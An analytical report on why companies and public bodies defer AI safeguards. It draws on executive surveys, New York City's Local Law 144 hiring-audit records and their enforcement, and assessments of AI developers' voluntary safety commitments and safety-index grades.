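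Companies may not change their rules even after an AI incident. IBM surveyed more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, and eight in ten said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports that only 40% of those organisations mentioned changing their AI governance policy in response. When deployment got ahead of governance, 56% of executives said they continued within agreed risk limits, and a third said they delayed deployment until governance was ready. Continuing can be reasonable if the limits are real, but the survey did not check what they were.

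### Safety reviews that delay AI projects

Other surveys seem to describe the opposite problem, reviews that delay AI projects. Protegrity, which sells data security software, published a survey of IT and security leaders in July 2026. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 82.9% of organisations had seen security or compliance reviews delay an AI project before it reached production. More than two thirds of the delayed projects stalled for at least a month, and nearly 30% for four months or longer. Lagonsin gives no sample size. OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, surveyed 1,200 decision-makers at organisations with yearly revenue of at least $100 million. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports that 96% of them said governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated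 at least one AI project in the past year.

Companies can easily meet a threshold of "at least one" case. If a review complicates one project in ten, a company with 30 projects has a 96% chance of having had such a case. The Protegrity figures on the length of delays are more useful, because a four-month wait matters however one counts companies.

A company can truthfully report in one survey that governance delays its AI projects and in another that it runs AI without oversight. For example, a company with 40 AI projects might send 20 to its AI committee, where six wait four months, and launch the other 20 without asking the committee. Such a split is plausible. In February 2026, EY surveyed 500 leaders in the US technology industry, and their answers put the share of department-run projects operating without formal approval or oversight at 52% (*Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies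 as oversight falls behind*, 2026).

Slow reviews can also cause the lack of oversight. In the OneTrust survey, 33% said that employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones were not available quickly enough. If a committee takes four months over every request, staff learn to stop sending them, and the committee never sees the riskiest ones. The remedy in that case is to review ordinary requests faster rather than drop the review, which is the only check on the rest.

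Managers often want both speed and control. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, commissioned by the consultancy Avanade. It reports that 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects and that 91% of these people also wanted more effective control, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* describes a smaller IBM survey of 100 British AI leaders. In that survey, 77 called risk and compliance processes a drag and 42 said their organisation did not clearly define or consistently apply its guardrails, so at least 19 gave both answers.

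When a review delays a launch, the unreviewed system at least stays out of use. The Protegrity survey also found that 81.6% of organisations had deployed AI in a reduced form because of security concerns, for instance by limiting what data an agent could reach. The research counts this as part of a "friction tax", but companies that limited an agent's access had adopted a safety measure.

Measuring deferral would require knowing how long a company takes to put a safeguard into use after learning of it, and none of these results gives that time. A survey could ask respondents to name the last AI safeguard they considered, the month someone first proposed it, and the month it came into use, if it ever did.

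### Surveys whose sponsors sell the remedy

Most sponsors of these surveys sell products or services that address the gaps they report. ISACA offers training and credentials. BSI published the international standard for AI management systems and certifies companies against it. EY and the audit firm Grant Thornton sell assurance and advice, and OneTrust and Protegrity sell software. Their figures may still be right, since a company that works in a field knows which questions to ask. But the sponsor chooses the wording and which result goes in the headline.

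In the Protegrity survey, 91.5% said it would be very or extremely valuable to have AI-ready data without roadblocks, made possible by "embedding protection inside the workflow". Most people would want data without roadblocks, and the second half of the question describes a product. In EY's technology poll, 85% put speed to market first, but the option they chose also mentioned managing ethical and regulatory risks as the technology evolves, so leaders could pick it without admitting to any neglect.

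Two surveys about audits show how much wording can affect survey results. Grant Thornton asked nearly 1,000 US business leaders whether they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, and 78% lacked strong confidence that they could, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprise leaders said they could pass an AI compliance audit today. A leader who is fairly confident of passing would be counted in both majorities. Schellman, which carries out such assessments, compared its 74% with the 27% who called their governance programme fully mature, and concluded that companies are less prepared than they think. That conclusion, like Grant Thornton's finding, gives companies a reason to hire an auditor.

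Press coverage also overstates some findings. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) described the 78% who lacked strong confidence that they could pass an audit as nearly eight in ten executives who say their company "couldn't pass" one. Another Grant Thornton result is ambiguous. Asked to name up to three reasons for disappointing results from AI, 46% chose "governance or compliance barriers", more than chose any other reason. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* presents this as the effect of too little governance, but some respondents may have meant that there was too much.

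EY (2025) asked top executives to match five AI risks with suitable controls, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY sells expertise in this area, and the score depends on which controls it accepted as right. Still, the result suggests that one cause of non-adoption is that executives do not know what to ask for, which they would be unlikely to volunteer.

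Neely reports that in the 2026 EY survey, 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review discovered problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Neely's summary does not include how serious the problems were, but if they were serious, skipping the review to meet a deadline was a risky shortcut.

### What interviews add

Interviews allow follow-up questions, unlike questionnaires with fixed answers. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees described unclear accountability, incentives that did not reward their work, and organisations that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. Their accounts suggest that organisations put off many safeguards, without rejecting them, until a newspaper article or a regulator's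 letter prompts action.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with staff who promoted ethical practices inside technology companies. The staff struggled to get attention in teams organised around product launches. Their results were hard to express in the metrics the companies used to judge performance, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern also put them at personal risk, particularly if they belonged to a marginalised group. Some proposals may therefore never reach a committee.

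Both studies relied on accounts from people who wanted more safeguards. A product manager might have said that a proposed test was vague, or that it would have delayed the launch without catching anything. Interviewing people on both sides of the same decision would give better evidence, but companies have little reason to allow it.

For *Industry Temperature Check* (2022), the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gathered views on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and vouching for them, from finance, recruitment and the makers of self-driving vehicles. The Centre found that companies lacked the skills to use assurance and were unsure which standards applied. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. The department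 attributed weak demand partly to buyers' limited understanding of AI risks and of what assurance offers.

These findings fit Akerlof's model of a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. But the assurance market has 524 suppliers and has not collapsed like the used-car market in that model, perhaps because most suppliers also earn money from other business. The department wants the sector to grow, so it too has an interest in attributing low demand to misunderstanding. But some companies may understand assurance well and doubt that it is worth the price.

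### Purchases that end without a decision

Sales calls record what buyers say before they know how a purchase will turn out. Matthew Dixon and Ted McKenna used software to analyse more than 2.5 million recorded sales conversations for *The JOLT Effect* (2022). They report that between 40% and 60% of potential deals ended with no decision. In 44% of these deals, the customer preferred to keep things as they were, and in the other 56%, the customer wanted to change but could not commit.

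A buyer who sees no need for monitoring may respond to evidence about incidents. Dixon and McKenna argue that the same evidence can make an undecided buyer more anxious, because that buyer already accepts the need and fears choosing wrongly. They advise sellers to make a clear recommendation, limit further research and reduce the risk of the purchase, for example with a trial or a way out of the contract. Offering a refund if a safety filter fails an agreed test should also reassure this buyer.

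The sales calls Dixon and McKenna analysed covered purchases of many kinds, and the published results do not isolate safety tools or AI. The software could only classify what customers told a salesperson, and customers who mean no often say "not now". Some customers must have been right not to buy, because the product was poor or the price too high. The data also cover only organisations already talking to a vendor, so they leave out those where nobody raised the matter. Dixon and McKenna sell advice to sales teams, which gives them a commercial interest in finding that customers are stuck rather than right not to buy.

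### Stated reasons and real ones

Respondents mostly blame rules, resources, unclear responsibility and competition. Security and compliance are the most common explanation in the surveys of companies. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, 59% named them among the top barriers to using more AI agents, and 77% said AI adoption was already outpacing governance, according to IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026).

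| Reason given | Who gives it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Security and compliance concerns | 59% of executives in the IBM survey, about AI agents | The project moves once someone has dealt with the concern |
| Too little information or too few resources | 49% of the German managers who suggested a cure for defensive decisions | Earlier decisions changed when the information arrived |
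| Nobody knows who decides | 37% in the Avanade survey said AI had confused who owns a decision | Decisions come faster after the organisation names an owner |
| Rivals are moving faster | 85% of technology leaders in the EY poll put speed to market first | The company skips only the measures that cost it time |

The German survey contains the clearest sign that such reasons can mislead. When the managers suggested cures, about half asked for more information or resources. But by the researchers' count, only 20% of the defensive decisions they described came from a lack of resources or information, while 64% had psychological motives, such as avoiding a conflict or giving in to a superior. Managers also blamed politics for defensive decisions, although those who worked under the direct influence of elected politicians reported no more of them than the others did. Artinger and colleagues suspect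 that politics served as a scapegoat.

People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Similarly, a committee could put off a safety measure because it prefers its current arrangement, yet sincerely say the reason was that the vendor's documents were incomplete.

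A company can check its stated reasons for delay against its own records. If an insurer's committee has put off buying ten tools over the past three years because it said it needed more evidence, the company can look up how often that evidence arrived and what the committee did next. When the committee received the evidence and then asked for something else, a lack of evidence probably did not cause the delay.

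## What employers and public agencies did when safeguards were required

Outsiders can seldom check managers' survey answers, but they can look for documents that companies must publish by law. Since July 2023, employers in New York City that rely heavily on automated tools to score, rank or screen job applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary of the results. Researchers have counted and read the audits, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

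### What the law requires and who decides whether it applies

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit before using the tool and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

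The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 meets the audit requirement by posting that figure. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no action on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

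The council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect in January 2023. The department that enforces it published draft rules in September 2022 and a second draft that December. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the department put off enforcement until April 2023 because of the number of public comments. It later moved the date again, to July. The city used the six months to settle what an audit must contain and who counts as an independent auditor, but employers could meanwhile use unaudited tools without being penalised.

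The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to the score, 30% to a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30% to an interview therefore needs an audit. If it swaps the weights of the score and the interview, it does not need one, although the software is the same and the employer may well reject the same people. Where a recruiter reads a ranked list from the top, nobody has set any weights, and the employer has to judge how much the ranking matters.

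The employer alone decides whether its tool is exempt, and it does not have to register the tool with the city or explain its decision. The vendor does not have to commission an audit, the department does not approve auditors, and there is no public register of audits.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). An earlier search by the *Cybersecurity Law Report*, which also used tips from lawyers and auditors, had found audit results from only five companies (Fleischer-Black, *NYC AI Audit Law*).

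Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The left-hand column below lists these reasons, and the right-hand column shows how the law's text applies to each.

| Why the students found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one and has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
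| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if that judgement is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has had an audit and keeps the results private to limit its risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
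| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance for cases where the public cannot tell whether an employer has failed to comply or is not covered. Researchers can count the employers that say they are covered and have complied, but not those that have failed to comply, because employers themselves decide whether they are covered.

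The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered half, the 18 audit reports would mean that 9% of covered employers had complied. If it covered one in ten, the rate would be 46%, and if it covered only the 18 that posted audits, the rate would be 100%. Surveys show that recruitment software is widespread, but Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for how many employers use the kind of tool the law describes.

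The count is also weak evidence of delay. Of the 373 employers without a report, only those waiting for an auditor are putting off a measure they accept they need, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from employers that use no tool. The 373 would also include any employer that gave up its tool to avoid the audit, even though the law had changed its behaviour. Whether applicants gained would depend on what replaced the tool, and no law requires employers to disclose bias among their human recruiters.

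### Why so few employers thought they were covered

The auditors had a closer view of employers' reasons. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of an automated hiring tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

In its notice of the final rules, the city gave a different account of the same history, saying that the department changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" after hearing from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. Not all the changes favoured employers, as the last revision widened the range of techniques that count as machine learning or AI. But the final rules kept the three-part test for how much a tool assists a decision, and an employer can fall outside that test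 without changing its software.

Groves and colleagues also found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. This is partly because the law obliges the employer to have the audit, while the vendor often holds the information the auditor needs. An employer that is willing to comply can therefore be delayed by a vendor that has no duty to respond quickly. Auditors also disagreed about who was qualified to do the work, which makes it harder for an employer to know whether its audit will stand up to scrutiny.

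These accounts come from a small group, some of whom make a living from audits and would have more work under a broader law. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and not every firm that had published an audit agreed to take part. The interviews are good evidence of how the work went wrong, but they don't show what proportion of employers were really exempt.

Employers also have a reason to avoid the audit besides its price. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which Wright and colleagues point out can cost far more than the city's fines. An employer that never commissions an audit has no bad result to disclose. For a manager who fears blame, an audit is worse than an ordinary purchase that might fail, because it could produce written evidence of a problem that nobody can yet prove.

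### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit, although more than 98% used software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between these figures does not measure how many companies broke it.

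The reports were hard to study even after the team had found them. Employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved it properly, so they had to leave it out. The total of 44 cannot be compared with the 18 employers that the students found, and is not evidence that compliance rose, because Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and also looked on auditors' websites.

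Most of the published results look reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different audit reports collected by Wright's team were above 0.8. But employers choose whether to publish, and those with poor results have the most to lose. The published ratios may therefore be better than those of hiring tools in general.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the law lets auditors leave them out of the calculation as long as the summary reports how many there were. In the specimen audit in New York City's rules, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the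 same, the ratio would fall to just under 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that the audited tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule.

Pooling data has a similar effect. Several employers that use the same tool may rely on one audit of their combined data. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. At another employer it selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 1. Together they have selected 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so both can publish a ratio of 0.8. Job seekers at the first employer would not learn that its own ratio is lower.

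Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the use of test data in place of data from real applicants, and measures that do not match how employers use the tools. For example, auditors of scoring tools report how often each group scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, that figure may be a poor guide to who gets an interview. An employer can meet every requirement and still not know whether its tool discriminates. This resembles adoption on paper, except that the audits do take place and the method set by the law limits what they can reveal.

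### The chance of being caught

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

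On those figures, the department caught about one potential violation in 17, or 6%. The true rate could be higher, because nobody has confirmed the 17 and one company may account for several, or lower, because the count was "at least 17". Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods used, and the way employers posted the results. Some of these are matters of judgement on which competent reviewers might differ.

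The 32 companies were also unusual, because the department had taken them from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so its check could not find employers that had published nothing. Those employers risked only a complaint, and complaints were rare. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says the department received very few over the two years.

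One reason was the telephone system. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. If a quarter of phone complaints reach the department and it recognises one violation in 17, a phone complaint has roughly a one in 68 chance of leading to a finding. The chance could be higher, since an official following up a specific complaint might look harder than one checking a list.

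An employer that considered only the city's fines could compare the price of an audit with the expected penalty for going without one. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. This figure ignores the lower cap on the first day's fine.

| Fine if the department finds the violation | Expected fine at 1 in 17 | Expected fine at 1 in 68 |
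|---|---|---|
| A single fine of $500 | $29 | $7 |
| 30 days at $1,500, or $45,000 | $2,600 | $660 |
| A year at $500 a day, or $182,500 | $10,700 | $2,700 |
| A year at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 | $32,200 | $8,100 |

An audit saves an employer money only if it costs less than the expected fine. At a hypothetical price of $20,000, it does so in just one of the eight cases, where the department charges the highest fine for every day of the year. If the department charged the lowest daily fine for a full year, it would need to catch more than 11% of violations for the audit to be cheaper. The fines would be larger if the department charged separately for each job posting or applicant. According to Wright and colleagues, the law's text does not make clear whether the department can do this for unaudited tools, although it does treat failing to notify an applicant as a separate violation.

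The calculation leaves out much of what companies care about, including bad publicity, discrimination suits and the wish to obey the law. Some employers published audits even though the expected fine was tiny, so fines cannot have been their only reason. Still, the calculation suggests that an employer unsure whether the law covered its tool had little financial reason to find out.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first argument is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. The argument about resources is more plausible. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics* shows that its office for labour standards had 13 investigators at the end of 2025, and that the department received 2,494 complaints about violations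 of worker protection laws that year, or about 190 per investigator. But lack of staff does not explain why, according to DLA Piper, the department neglected its own enforcement workbook and did not consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

Relying on complaints also works better for some laws than others. A worker who is underpaid can see it on the payslip, but a rejected applicant usually does not know whether the employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it gave the score, and so has no basis for a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff disagreed, saying that the department had this power but rarely used it.

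### Enforcement in 2026

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer complaint instructions, better reviews of audits and more use of outside technical help. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, though it might look at some of them. The steps it declined are the ones most likely to reach employers that have published nothing. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells such audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, as do law firms that advise on the law.

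In January 2026 Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes his first ten months. The mayor announced plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and in September the department created a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. It also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm workers or consumers. But the big penalties came under other laws. DoorDash, a food delivery company, agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged violations of the city's rules for delivery workers.

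The DoorDash settlement also requires the company to set up a monitoring system that lets workers send details of their trips straight to the department. Local Law 144 has no equivalent, and officials will not learn which employers use hiring tools just by adding staff. Researchers could better test the new policy by checking the same 391 employers again. If many more had posted audits, tougher enforcement would be a likely reason, although later laws elsewhere requiring audits or notices could also have contributed.

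### Public agencies and their own AI

Public agencies have often been slow to put safeguards on the AI they use, even when their own government required it. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system but must give written reasons and report the waiver to the budget office.

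A waiver therefore leaves a record, unlike a New York employer's private conclusion that its tool is exempt, but the number of waivers would be a poor measure of compliance. Agencies themselves decide which systems are high-impact, so an agency with no waivers may have installed every safeguard or may have classified few of its systems that way. An agency with many may be neglecting its duties or may be more candid than the others.

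The Comptroller's first audit of how New York City agencies govern AI covered January 2019 to November 2022. The 2023 report described the agencies' approaches as incomplete and ad hoc, and made three recommendations to the city's technology office. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the Comptroller found that the office had "partially implemented" each one, according to Smart Cities Dive. The office had not yet finished requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality and for monitoring accuracy and bias, or a definition of acceptable use.

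City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of its tools. But some of those assessments were voluntary for agencies, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used. It still had no complete inventory, even though a city law requires a yearly report on algorithmic tools. A spokesman said that the latest report, in March, documented a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies were using more tools, reporting them more honestly, or both.

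"Partially implemented" can describe an agency that has done nine tenths of the work or one that has set up a committee and stopped. The steps City & State describes as complete are mostly documents and meetings, while the unfinished ones would limit what an agency could do with a tool. This suggests that the easier half came first, which the count of three partly implemented recommendations does not show. The count also does not show harm. The follow-up examined how the city governs its tools rather than how accurate they are, and an agency with no formal bias checks may have a tool that treats everyone fairly.

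The city has required an independent yearly audit of covered hiring tools since 2023, for both private employers and its own agencies, but it made some risk assessments of its other tools optional. The council has since passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. City Hall has allocated six positions to the office but had announced nothing more about its work by the time of the follow-up audit. Agencies appeared largely to continue their existing uses of AI in the meantime.

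## What developers did compared with what they promised

New York could fine an employer that skipped its audit. Developers of the largest AI models, by contrast, have made most of their safety promises voluntarily, and governments often collected these promises without setting up a way to check them. Researchers have since done some of the checking by comparing what developers publish with what they promised.

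### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included red-teaming their models, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and marking AI-generated images and sound.

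Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for an indicator if the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

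Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and at first they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. One, for instance, asks companies to work on "protecting children" but sets no standard for whether they have done so. Meta earned that point for its work with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A single indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, the entire gap between OpenAI and Anthropic (80%).

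Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give the data company Palantir 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Apart from Palantir, only Anthropic had described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal weights.

### What a zero means

A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the scorers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A developer might protect its model weights well but not describe how, since the details could help a thief.

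The promise hardly applied to some companies. Several mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard, and Meta at the time gave away the weights of its main model. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign it without taking on any obligations. Similarly, an employer in New York could decide that its hiring tool fell outside the law.

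Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws. Such a reward works only if outsiders know about it, so a company has no reason to keep one secret. These zeros are therefore better evidence that companies did not adopt the measure than the ten or eleven zeros on weight security, even though the average score for rewards was higher, at 34%. Even on weight security, some disclosure must be possible without giving much away, because at least one company met every indicator.

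Companies could also score well on a commitment that did not apply to them. The commitment to mark AI-generated content has the highest average, 92%, but only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce images or sound. The other eight earned points because they had nothing to mark. The eight that did still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them sit on the steering committee of an industry group that sets a common standard for labelling content, so each company doesn't have to invent its own.

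The large companies in that group are not typical of the market. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority of the providers had adequate watermarking (*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act*). The White House text also left out writing. OpenAI developed a watermark for writing but did not release it.

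A good score on weight security does not show that the protection is strong enough. Excluding Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top score of 67% with Microsoft. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from December 2026 that places both companies at or below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That may keep out criminals but probably not a capable foreign government. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against such attackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the required level. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores from 2024, but the leading companies also had real weaknesses in their security.

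### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

About 3 of the 34 percentage points in the gap come from the scoring itself. One indicator gives companies a point for belonging to a body whose members share information about risks, and companies mostly earned it through the Forum. The Forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help its members comply, and members may have learned from them both what to do and how to document it.

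Selection probably matters more. The members build the kind of model the commitments describe, and all six were among the seven companies that signed first. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already matched the commitments. The seventh early signer, Inflection, was not a member and scored only 37%. This is weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early, because Inflection is a single company and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in 2024.

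Forum members stood out less on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities measure how much developers disclose about their main models, including the training data and what happens after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle of the 2025 ranking, while IBM came top with 95 points out of 100. IBM had scored 53% on the White House commitments. The index's average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added harder questions and new companies, such as xAI, which scored 14, so the drop does not show that the same companies became more secretive.

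### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct than the White House study and relies on judgement rather than yes-or-no questions. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the latest as of early December, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine developers, using public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven academics and policy experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

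The table sets these results beside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Published a safety framework | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
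| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | No | No |

Seven of the eight developers in both editions scored lower in the 2026 edition, but the top three each fell by less than a tenth of a point. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. The 2026 edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and criticism of the companies' record in these areas may have lowered scores even where safety practices had not changed.

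Not answering the survey also lowers a company's score. The five companies that answered took the first five places and averaged 1.83, while the four that did not averaged 0.58. Reviewers have less evidence about a company that does not reply, and it scores badly on the indicator, one of 37, that records whether it replied. xAI, whose score nearly halved, did not reply, for the first time since the index began. Causation could run the other way, because a company with few safety practices has less to put in a survey.

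Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The Institute organised that call, and a careful developer could reasonably decline to sign it. The index therefore partly measures agreement with the Institute's views, although one indicator among 37 cannot have changed the ranking much.

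### Independent audits and promises to pause

The reviewers found that almost no developer had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed commitments, including third-party checks on whether the company follows its procedures, while another said Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Both comments could be accurate if the company has promised checks that nobody has yet carried out. In that case, Anthropic may have adopted the commitment only on paper, or the checks may not be due yet.

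When outsiders tested models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered them payment, and other developers disclosed little about how independent the testers were or how freely they could publish. Testing also finished late at OpenAI, which reported that staff had already used its model widely inside the company for a while before outsiders were done. None of the nine developers had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Since evidence collection closed in June, OpenAI has begun its pilot with four outside assessors, so it may now do better on independent review.

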